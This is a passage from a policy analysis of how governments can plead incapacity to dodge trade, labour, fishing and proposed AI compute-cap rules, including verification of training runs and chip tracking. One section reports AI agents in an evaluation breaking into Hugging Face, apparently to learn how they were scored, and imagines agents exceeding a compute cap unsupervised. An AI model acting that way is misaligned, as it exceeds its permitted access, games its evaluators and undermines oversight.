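The EU therefore cannot easily tell incapacity from laxity even among its own members, whose customs offices it can visit. Italy faces no automatic loss when its exports to Kyrgyzstan surge. Kyrgyzstan bears the consequence, although customs officers in Genoa or Hamburg could also have stopped the trade.

### Labour rules and the excuse of limited resources

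Trade agreements usually require governments to enforce their own labour laws, so that companies cannot cut costs by mistreating workers. Under CAFTA-DR, which the United States signed with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic in 2004, a government that failed to act still complied if its inaction resulted from "a bona fide decision regarding the allocation of resources". A government feigning incapacity could use this exception by saying that it had sent its labour inspectors to more urgent work, and a complainant would then have to question whether that decision was honest.

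The United States brought the first labour case under such an agreement, against Guatemala. American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008, and a panel ruled against the United States in June 2017, even though it found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight workplaces on behalf of 74 workers whom employers had wrongly dismissed.

The agreement covered only failures that formed a "sustained or recurring course" of inaction and affected trade between the parties. The panel took the second condition to mean that the failure had to give an exporter some competitive advantage. The United States proved this for only one employer, which was not enough to show a recurring course. The panel's decision did not depend on the exception for resources.

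The United States had to prove how much an exporter gained from ignoring a court order, even though it did not have to prove what the Guatemalan government intended. The best evidence of that gain is in the exporter's accounts. Removing intent from the test helps a complainant very little if another element depends on evidence that only the other side holds.

The USMCA changed both rules. A panel must presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade or investment unless the accused government shows otherwise. Under this rule, Guatemala would have had to show that the dismissals at those workplaces did not affect trade, and the United States might well have won. Under the USMCA, governments may still set priorities among their labour inspections, but they cannot use those priorities or other decisions about enforcement resources to excuse a breach.

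### Cases against single factories

The USMCA's more original feature is the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, a procedure against individual workplaces. Anyone can complain to the US government that a factory in Mexico is denying its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. US officials have 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, they ask Mexico to review the case and can delay the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, which leaves the owner unsure how much duty will be owed.

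Mexico has ten days to say whether it will carry out a review and 45 days to complete it. If it finds a violation, the two governments agree on a plan to correct it. If they disagree, an independent panel can ask to visit the factory and can rule on the case. The factory may then lose its tariff benefits or pay a penalty on its exports. For repeated violations, the United States can extend these measures to similar goods from the same owner's other factories and eventually refuse the goods.

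The first case concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, in central Mexico. In April 2021 its workers were voting on whether to keep their union contract when the Mexican labour ministry stopped the vote because of irregularities, including destroyed ballots. The United States asked for a review in May. In August the workers voted again, with observers present, and rejected the contract. The following February, about nine months after the American request, they elected an independent union. The Guatemalan case, by contrast, had taken nine years to reach a ruling that changed nothing for the workers.

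By early 2025 the United States had used the procedure more than thirty times, and the two governments had settled most of the cases without a panel. The first panel to rule, in 2024, decided that it had no jurisdiction over a mine dispute that dated back to a 2007 strike. These cases show that a government can act quickly when it has to judge one factory rather than a whole labour ministry. The number of cases does not measure union rights across Mexico, since complaints come from places where workers have help from a union or a campaign group.

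The procedure is also easier on an honest government. A Mexican labour inspector who is too weak to make a large company comply can warn the company that it may lose access to the American market. An owner who breaks the rules bears most of the loss, though workers also suffer if orders stop. Congress also set aside $180 million to help Mexico carry out its labour reforms.

The method works only if the violator has something to lose that it cannot easily move. A company that trades in chips can reopen under a new name at a new address over a weekend, which a car plant cannot do. Sanctions on firms that reroute goods have this weakness, which is partly why the EU moved from targeting firms to targeting whole countries. The USMCA's rule about other factories with the same owner helps only if officials can identify the owner.

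### Warnings and bans over illegal fishing

The EU is one of the world's largest importers of fish and uses its buying power against states that do not control illegal fishing. Under Regulation 1005/2008, which has applied since 2010, most imported sea fish need a certificate in which the vessel's flag state confirms that the catch was legal. The Commission uses suspicious certificates, port inspections and reports from regional fishing bodies to assess how well a state supervises its vessels. Officials then visit the country and discuss the problems.

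If the talks fail, the Commission issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and specifies what needs to change. Trade continues during this stage. If the state still does too little, the Commission identifies it as non-cooperating, and the member states can vote by qualified majority to list it. Once it is listed, the EU refuses fish caught by vessels flying its flag. The ban ends when the state shows that it has corrected the problem.

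Sri Lanka received a warning in 2012. Two years later the Commission decided that the country had not done enough, and the ban took effect in January 2015. Sri Lanka then tightened its laws and fitted vessels with tracking equipment, and the EU lifted the ban in 2016. Thailand, a much larger exporter, received its warning in April 2015. It rewrote its fishing law, tracked its vessels by satellite and set up inspection centres in its ports. The Commission withdrew the warning in January 2019 without imposing a ban.

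Both governments proved able to do much more than they had been doing. As with the UAE's money-laundering reforms, outside advice and time may explain the change as well as pressure does. The effect of a warning does not always last. Ghana's yellow card was lifted in 2015, but the country received another in 2021.

The fishing system is the least automatic of the three. The Commission considers whether a state has met its duties under international law, which are largely duties of due diligence, and not just how much illegal fish its vessels landed. It must also take account of limits on developing countries' capacity to monitor fishing. This protects honest weak states, but it also lets a government plead that it has too few patrol boats. The Commission can respond by asking for steps that cost little, such as removing a notorious vessel from the register. A state that refuses even these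 has a much weaker excuse.

### The cost to honest weak states

An automatic measure can punish a government for something it cannot control. Marat Musuraliev, a Kyrgyz economist, told RFE/RL that if private companies profit from evading sanctions and the EU then punishes the country, everyone in it will bear the consequences. He also worried that investors would stay away. A ban on two kinds of goods could deter them even if its direct cost were small.

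A narrow ban reduces the problem. Suppose the automatic loss of 12 comes from a ban on selling chips to the port country, with 10 from the lost re-export trade and 2 from the cost to local firms that wanted chips for themselves. A government that profits from the re-exports loses the full 12, while an honest government, which never wanted the re-exports, loses only 2. The honest government's expected payoff is then 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 instead of −4.6. Both governments would lose the same amount from a tariff on the country's textiles. In practice, the gap under the chip ban would be smaller, since an honest government also cares about dockworkers who lose their jobs when the trade ends.

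Notice periods give an honest government time to ask for help. Thailand had almost four years under its yellow card for illegal fishing. Kyrgyzstan said in February 2026 that it knew of the proposed ban only from the press, though the EU's sanctions envoy had been holding talks with it. The envoy had little to offer, because his mandate does not let him provide financial incentives. Long notice periods suit fish better than machine tools or chips, because traders can use the time to ship as many tools or chips as possible.

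Joint controls may be the best protection. The partners could suspend the ban for as long as their inspectors worked alongside local customs officers and the re-exports fell. If hosting the inspectors lowers the government's payoff by 1 and it keeps its aid, an honest weak state receives 5 − 1 = 4. A feigning government that accepts loses the re-export trade and also receives 4, which is better than the −1.6 it would get by refusing. Both therefore accept, the re-export of chips stops, and nobody has to decide which government was honest. A government that accepted and then warned the traders before each inspection would gain little, because the partners would reinstate the ban when re-exports failed to fall.

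Under this arrangement, the partners do give aid to a state that may not need it. A capable state that already enforces the rule receives 0, so it might feign incapacity to get the 4 as well, unless the partners also reward states that enforce the rule without aid.

Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, made a similar offer, proposing an independent audit to show that his country's banks complied with sanctions (Thompson, 2026, *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*). The EU sanctioned two of the banks in April anyway. An audit of banks would not have shown where the machine tools went, but accepting the offer would have tested whether it was sincere.

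### Whether powerful states escape

The German research institute ifo found that 36% of the European military goods rerouted to Russia went through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the United Arab Emirates (De La Feld, 2026, *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*). That leaves at most 15% for Kyrgyzstan and all other countries combined, yet the EU has used its tool only against Kyrgyzstan. Turkey is a candidate for EU membership and a much bigger customer, and China could retaliate.

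The other systems are similarly lopsided. Under the USMCA, Mexico can bring a case over an American factory only if the factory is already under an order from the American labour board, while the United States can act on a complaint about almost any Mexican factory that exports. China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet, but the EU had not given it a yellow card by 2025.

Someone still has to decide when to apply an automatic trigger, which leaves room for the favouritism it was supposed to reduce. The EU needs unanimity for a ban on a third country, so one member with a large export industry can protect a customer. RFE/RL's diplomatic sources thought Germany might oppose even the Kyrgyz ban to protect its machinery exports. Hungary and Slovakia held up the whole sanctions package for two months over matters that had little to do with Kyrgyzstan.

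The EU may have had a fair reason to start with Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyz demand for machine tools is small, so a large increase in imports is easier to recognise as rerouting than in Turkey, which has a big manufacturing industry. Thompson describes Kyrgyzstan as a test case, and the law firm Kinstellar notes that the EU could apply the same analysis of trade data to other countries. A ban on two kinds of goods is also easier to impose on a major partner than general sanctions. If the EU takes no such step against Turkey or the Emirates in the next few years, the charge of favouritism will be hard to answer.

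Powerful states have faced some pressure. Rerouted exports fell in early 2024 while the EU was pressing intermediary countries through diplomacy, and such a large fall would have been very unlikely if the biggest routes had stayed fully open. Governments may give way more easily in private talks than after a public listing, but outsiders cannot then check what they promised.

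## Where an AI agreement would leave room for denial

Suppose an AI agreement contains the cap from the earlier example, which bars anyone from training a model with more compute than 10,000 H100-equivalents supply in 100 days, or a million chip-days. Each party has to police its own territory. A party that wants a stronger model than the cap allows could let someone else train it and deny any involvement.

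| Who trains the model | What the state gains | What it would say |
|---|---|---|
| A company at home | A stronger AI industry, and use of the model | "Our regulator had neither the access nor the staff" |
| A company that rents compute abroad | The same, with no violation on its own territory | "Nothing happened here, so ask the host" |
| A developer in a country outside the agreement | A copy of the model | "That was a foreign project under foreign law" |
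| A company that reports an accident | Whatever the accident produced | "Nobody decided to do this" |

### A company at home

A laboratory that goes over the cap can hide what its chips are doing, though it can hardly hide the chips themselves, because ten thousand of them draw as much electricity as a small town. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that finding a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings and similar outside measurements could distinguish the two uses if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise them.

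A regulator could instead make the laboratory account for its chips' time by logging every job. The regulator would re-run samples to check the log, and the two parties would work out whether enough unexplained time remained for a violation. A data centre with 40,000 H100-equivalents has 4 million chip-days in any 100 days, so a quarter of its time could go unexplained before a run over the cap became possible. At a centre with 400,000, only 2.5% could. A regulator can therefore plead technical difficulty most convincingly at the largest data centres.

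Companies can also split a run across several sites. Three centres with 5,000 chips each would together pass the cap on day 67, and a regulator that monitored only sites with more than 10,000 chips would miss all three. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to use this method under an agreement, and think inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres.

A government's claim that its regulator lacks access is weaker. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that physical access can often replace technology that nobody has built yet. Much of that technology would let rival states check each other without exposing trade secrets. A regulator inspecting a company in its own country has less need of it, because the law can let the regulator read the company's logs and require it to keep them confidential. If the regulator lacks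 access, the main reason is that the government has not passed such a law. A shortage of staff is easier to believe, since anyone able to read those logs could probably earn far more at the company.

Baker and colleagues note that partners could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a government can keep inspectors out just as well without refusing, by blaming a weak regulator for the lack of access.

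### Renting compute abroad

If each state has to police only its own territory, a company's home government breaks no duty when the company trains a model in another country. The duty to police that training falls on the host country, but the home country can still get the model.

Chinese companies have already trained models abroad to get around a shortage of chips. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). They planned to build AI models in Malaysian data centres that had advanced Nvidia chips and take the models back to China. No chips had to cross a border, so a customs search for smuggled servers would not have detected the plan.

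Malaysia's trade ministry replied that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It also said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods there and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". The permit rule that Malaysia introduced the next month covers chips that leave the country or pass through it, so it does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and are rented out.

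The rental was also generally legal under American rules. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could sell to it there without a licence.

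American officials were slow to close this gap. In December 2025 the sponsors of a Senate bill said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that authority (Baker McKenzie, 2026, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). In August a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). By 12 November the companies were rushing to secure more capacity before the law changed (International Business Times, 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*).

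A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security took effect a week later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, far below the 10,000 in the example. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that networked data centres count together, and that an operator also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The law firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so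 the government may not accept that all of those rentals were lawful.

The rule leaves the route partly open. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. A Chinese retailer could rent chips for recommendations and secretly train something else on them. American companies can still rent in Malaysia, and the rule exempts them from the new licence for shipping chips there if they meet reporting requirements. An agreement that capped companies from both countries would also have to cover American tenants.

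### What the host can see

Malaysia has a large stake in these tenants. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. A source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that, because of the American rule, up to half of the capacity that operators in South-East Asia have signed for may never be built. No official figures support the source's estimate, but even a much smaller loss would give the government a reason not to examine the tenants closely.

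A host government also has trouble seeing who uses the data centres in its territory. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. In an arrangement like this, the host government regulates the data centre's owner, which knows the least of the three companies. The owner knows its tenant and the tenant knows its customer, but only the customer may know what it is training.

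On 12 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he was considering a law to fill the gap, which would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, location and number of chips.

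The government's position changed quickly. By 18 November it was investigating Speedmatrix, though Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and that "we cannot simply accuse", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later, after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the investment authority, on his ministry's instructions, told data centres not to host or serve any of those companies.

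Johari's plea was probably true when he made it, since renting out chips broke no Malaysian law that he knew of. But the ministry could have sent operators a notice without a new law, and it could have asked them much earlier who their customers were. It is harder to tell whether the ministry held back on purpose. The American blacklist gave it names it could act on, and most people would want a minister to ask for shipping documents before accusing a company.

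BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, also lists blacklisting as a possible penalty. Tolerating evasion implies that a government knew about it and could have acted, so American officials will have to decide whether a host in Malaysia's position was unwilling or unable to stop it.

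### A host outside the agreement

A country that never joined the agreement can host a training run of any size without breaking a promise. Suppose a state bank in a member country lends a non-member country the money for a data centre. A company from the non-member country trains a model there on 50,000 chips, and a copy reaches the member country. The member country's government says that the bank made an ordinary loan and that the model is a foreign product.

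A member that benefits from an outside training run could truthfully say it had no part in it, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Partners would have more reason for suspicion if the member's own engineers did the work, or if its companies had the model months before anyone else.

A copied model would probably arrive unnoticed, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Chips are easier to follow, so Scher and Thiergart propose tracking them from the factory rather than searching the world for secret data centres. They add that keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation an agreement needs.

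Baker and colleagues say that one of the broader challenges for verification is getting every state that hosts large amounts of compute to participate, because a host outside the agreement could misuse its chips or rent them to a party. They suggest using export controls, energy policy, diplomacy and pressure to keep chips in cooperative states. They also warn that violations become easier as factories produce more and faster chips and developers find more efficient algorithms, so these measures should work best in the early years. If chips became four times as fast, an outside host would need 2,500 of them, rather than 10,000, to supply the equivalent of a million of today's chip-days in 100 days.

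### Accidents and AI agents

A company may also go over the cap by accident. Its engineers might restart a failed run and forget to count the compute already used. Increasingly, the company can also say that its AI agents did something nobody asked for.

A government that told its partners that its AI agents had acted on their own could point to a real precedent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. OpenAI had little to gain from the break-in, and California later sued the company over it, so it is hard to believe that the company wanted it.

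The excuse is more believable when the run is short. On 10,000 chips, a run takes 100 days to reach the cap, and throughout that time managers would have to overlook the electricity bills and the colleagues waiting for chips. On 400,000 chips, it takes two and a half days, so agents that controlled the cluster's scheduling could in principle pass the cap over a weekend, before anyone checked.

A director could also make a violation look accidental. He might give the agents control of the cluster and tell them to make the model as good as possible by Monday, without mentioning the cap. The logs would then show that the agents chose to exceed it. The company could blame the agents, the government could blame the company, and investigators would find no order from either.

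California's lawsuit alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which would make OpenAI responsible even though it did not intend the attack. Partners to an agreement could make a similar argument against a government that let companies run agents without compute limits. But that government's country would still have a model that the agreement forbids. The company could offer to delete the model, but outsiders could not be sure that it had kept no copy.

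### Whether a government was behind it

Most research on verification is about detecting violations. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a major part in AI development and that well-resourced states are the ones trying to cheat. Partners that find a forbidden run know whom to blame if a state is running the project, but not if a private company is running it and the government says it did not know.

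Baker and colleagues identify a further challenge in determining whether a company's violation has government backing, and whether a cloud provider or its customer is at fault. They think such challenges "may be manageable" and suggest a duty to report. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own computers or territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the violation, the party it reports is probably to blame, but if it stays silent, it is probably complicit.

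How much silence reveals depends on how likely an honest government would have been to notice. Suppose, as before, that 40% of the governments that fail to stop violations are feigning, and that feigners never report. If an honest government notices nine runs in ten, silence raises the probability of feigning to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 87%.

If the state notices only two in ten, its silence raises the probability to just 45%. A reporting duty therefore works well against a capable state and poorly against a weak one. A state that pretends to be weak gets some of the same protection.

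A complicit government can also report late. If a run on 40,000 chips starts on 1 January, it passes the cap on 25 January. A government that reports the run in April, after the company has finished, has technically met its duty to report and can expect credit for it. To show that the delay was deliberate, partners would have to know when officials first noticed the run, which is about as hard to establish as whether they approved of it.

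Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblowing, which needs no new technology. The chance that someone will report a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Many employees will know about a large training run, so there is a fair chance that one will report it, but far fewer will know that a minister privately encouraged it.

### Chemicals, fish and AI

The ban on CFC-11 and the EU's rules on illegal fishing also depend on governments controlling private firms, but the firms and the harm are different from those in AI.

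| | CFC-11 | Sea fishing | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can break the rule | Many small factories | Thousands of vessels | The few companies that can get thousands of chips |
| What outsiders can measure | The gas in the air | Vessel movements and landings | Chip sales, buildings and power use, but not the training |
| What enforcement leaves behind | Gas that leaks from old foam | Depleted stocks that may recover | A model that its owner can copy and go on using |

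The small number of companies makes it harder to believe a government that says it can't enforce the agreement. A government may not know about every foam workshop, but if only five AI companies in its country are able to break the cap, it can easily contact all of them.

However, partners in an AI agreement have less to measure. Other countries detected CFC-11 in their air samples, but a forbidden training run gives off only heat, and so does permitted computing.

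Partners would also have much less time to act than they had with CFC-11 or Thailand's fishing fleet, where an improvement after several years was still worth having. If partners spent a year deciding whether a government could have stopped a training run, that country's companies would have used the model for most of that year. An agreement that held competitors back would also make cheating more rewarding, because an AI model loses value as competitors catch up, which currently happens fast, and the cheat's lead would last longer if they were slowed.

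### Large powers and small hosts

The United States and China would find it harder than a small host to convince anyone that they could not enforce the cap. Their leading AI companies are based at home, where officials can summon the directors and read the accounts. Both governments employ many engineers and have large intelligence services. A good inspectorate would cost a tiny fraction of what their companies spend on chips.

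The United States and China have both taken actions that would make it harder for them to claim incapacity. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now expects data centres around the world to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Since the US government demands this of companies in Johor, it cannot easily claim that it is unable to ask the same of companies in Virginia. China showed its capacity when it limited imports of Nvidia's H20 chip and cracked down on CFC-11.

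Some of their excuses would still be partly true. They have the largest clusters, where chips are hardest to account for and a run can pass the cap in days. American agencies need legal authority to act, and the senators who said in 2025 that BIS had none over remote access seem to have been sincere. But eleven months later BIS found a way to restrict much of that access by licensing the chips instead, so partners who hear that an American regulator lacks the power to act should ask how long getting it would take. In China, provincial officials may protect a local company without telling Beijing, as county officials probably did with the foam factories.

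A small host has better excuses for not knowing what a cluster is training. The tenant's owners, customers and records may all be abroad, and the government may employ nobody who could work it out from a log. These excuses do not apply to counting buildings and chips. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, and an official visiting two a week could see them all in just over a year. A small host's claim not to know how many chips it has is therefore much less believable than a claim not to know what they are computing.

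Enforcement also costs some countries more than others. If the United States or China inspects its AI laboratories strictly, the laboratories have few other places to move their staff and data centres. A small country that hosts data centres may lose the next one to a neighbour if it is strict. Some of what looks like incapacity there will be fear of losing investment, and partners will disagree about whether that makes enforcement unbearably costly.

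## Designing an AI agreement so that denial does not pay

Negotiators who wanted to close off these excuses could start from an existing draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full text with commentary. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Smaller runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

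Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100 chips would reach the ban's threshold in 1.2 days. That is about 11,700 chip-days, far below the million in the earlier example, and some 2025 models had already passed it. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their text is still useful for testing provisions against denial, because its wording is precise enough to show which excuses would still work.

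| Provision | Excuse it removes | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of result | "We did everything we could" | Dispute whether the run crossed the limit |
| Duty to know and report | "We did not know" | Falsify the log or report late |
| Minimum capacity | "Our regulator has no staff" | Keep an inspectorate that exists only on paper |
| Certified countries | "That was a foreign project" | Use chips made or stockpiled outside the system |
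| Location checks | "We cannot check every crate" | Leave the chips in place and misuse them there |
| Automatic consequences | "Nobody has shown that it was our fault" | Hide the chips from the count |

### A duty of result

Article I of the draft states that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Under Article V, each party "ensures" that every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, is in a declared and monitored facility. In the genocide and seabed cases, courts read "prevent" and "ensure" as requiring a party to make an effort, not to guarantee the result. Under that reading, a government with six inspectors could argue that it had done all it could. To rule out this defense, the text would have to add that a party is in breach if a forbidden run takes place on its territory, whatever steps it took.

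The draft is stricter about intent. Article II presumes that any unauthorised development over the limits aims at superintelligence. If a company's AI agents passed the limit over a weekend, neither the company nor its government could excuse it as an accident.

A strict duty of result would hurt honest governments. Article V gives parties 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip line, but according to an appendix to the draft, registering clusters that small is expected to take until the second year. On day 121, most parties with many small clusters would be in breach, including those trying hardest to comply. Their partners would then have to decide whom to pursue, probably by guessing who had acted in good faith.

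A duty of result makes more sense where governments can deliver the result. In the same appendix, authorities are expected to register clusters of 1,000 chips within ten days. An agreement could hold states strictly responsible for clusters of that size and require only proper effort with smaller ones.

### A duty to know and to report

Under Article IV, a party that discovers a forbidden run must halt and report it. On its own, this rule would reward a government for not looking. The draft also requires parties to report every run above the lower limit before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. If a run goes unreported, partners do not have to prove when officials noticed it. Parties must also update their register of chips every 90 days, with serial numbers where these exist, so a host state cannot easily claim not to know which chips it hosts.

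A duty to report forbidden training runs works poorly against weak states if they may have failed to notice the runs. Cameras, power meters and logs in every large data centre would help these states notice them, so silence would be stronger evidence that a state had chosen not to report.

A government could still pass on a false log. The draft lets inspectors re-run declared jobs to check them, but its low limit makes the accounting very demanding. A data centre with 400,000 chips could reach that limit in 42 minutes, so an hour's gap in its records could hide a forbidden run. Under the million-chip-day cap, the gap would have to last two and a half days. A stricter cap therefore makes a technical excuse more believable at the largest sites. As a partial solution, Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips connected this way could run models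 that answer customers' questions but could not do large-scale training.

### Capacity as a condition for hosting

Hosting a large data centre is a choice, like sponsoring a seabed mine, so an agreement could require governments to prove that they can enforce its rules as a condition of hosting one. Article VII partly does this. If the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the draft would create, cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must check that they stay off. A government that let its own inspectorate decay could therefore lose its data centres. The rule also discourages governments from manufacturing incapacity, because it applies whatever the reason for the inspectorate's weakness.

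The draft sets no minimum for national staff or powers, but negotiators could add one. Before a large data centre opened, the host country would need a law that lets inspectors enter, access to import and electricity records, and enough inspectors to check the site. The operator could pay for the inspectors through a yearly fee, which would make it hard for the host to claim that it had no money for inspections. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 chips cost about $310 million. A yearly fee of 0.5% of that would raise roughly $1.6 million, enough for about fifteen inspectors at $100,000 each.

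Financial centres have shown how easily a government can pass good laws and not enforce them, so partners would have to test a country's inspectorate as well as read its rules. They could pick fifty chip serial numbers at random and ask the inspectorate to produce those chips within two days.

A state that later claimed incapacity would receive a joint inspection team at once, and its chips could run as long as the team had access. As with joint controls on re-exports, nobody would first have to decide whether the claim was honest. Under the draft, the United States and China would fund the inspectorate's regular budget, so a poor host would not have to.

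### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's rules and enforcement met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

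The draft by Scher and colleagues uses membership in a similar way. Parties normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. This could work because so few companies supply them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those chips. People in non-member countries could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, so they would not lose access to AI altogether.

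Certification mainly removes the excuse that a violation was a foreign project under foreign law, because a country outside the system would struggle to get the chips. Article VIII addresses companies that spread forbidden research over several countries by barring parties from funding, hosting or assisting it. Scher and colleagues have in mind a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Each of those governments has its own duty and cannot simply refer investigators to the next. The article covers research, so an agreement would also need an equally explicit rule for training runs.

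Certification burdens a whole country, including firms that never handled a smuggled chip. The certifiers' judgements may also be political, or as unreliable as the official ratings on company ownership that Sharman checked. Withdrawing a certificate from a big trading partner would be especially hard, as the EU's reluctance to act against Turkey suggests.

A trade ban would also affect some countries more than others. China makes its own AI chips and already has a large stock of smuggled ones. Certification puts the most pressure on small and middle-sized hosts that have to import all their chips.

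### Chips that report where they are

Enforcement would rely less on customs officers if chips could prove their location. In a delay-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Johor takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but would have to extract the key to make it look nearer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated such checks on H100s.

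Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July senators were planning to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Beijing said the three bills threatened global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

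Support grew in November after the Megaspeed scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders were expected to release the text within days. The act was not yet law as of 5 December.

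*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's version of the bill, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips but lets it choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner can prepare for a periodic audit, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support the point. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. However, the bill has one clause well suited to the problem of denial, which requires Commerce to write a rule making companies report to BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The missing confirmation would then be a reason to investigate, regardless of what local customs had seen.

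The industry disagrees about whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new feature. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say the checks would let BIS concentrate its few staff on real smuggling and approve more exports.

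An international agreement could not adopt this system unchanged. The act would cover only exports from the United States, so it would leave out chips that stay in the country and chips made in China. The Chinese government would also not trust signals that only Americans could read. Finally, a chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its declared data centre.

Hardware could in principle limit use as well. The draft allows inspectors to rely on devices that remotely switch off chips whose activity nobody can verify. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable government, and they want people on site until then.

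### Consequences for unexplained chips

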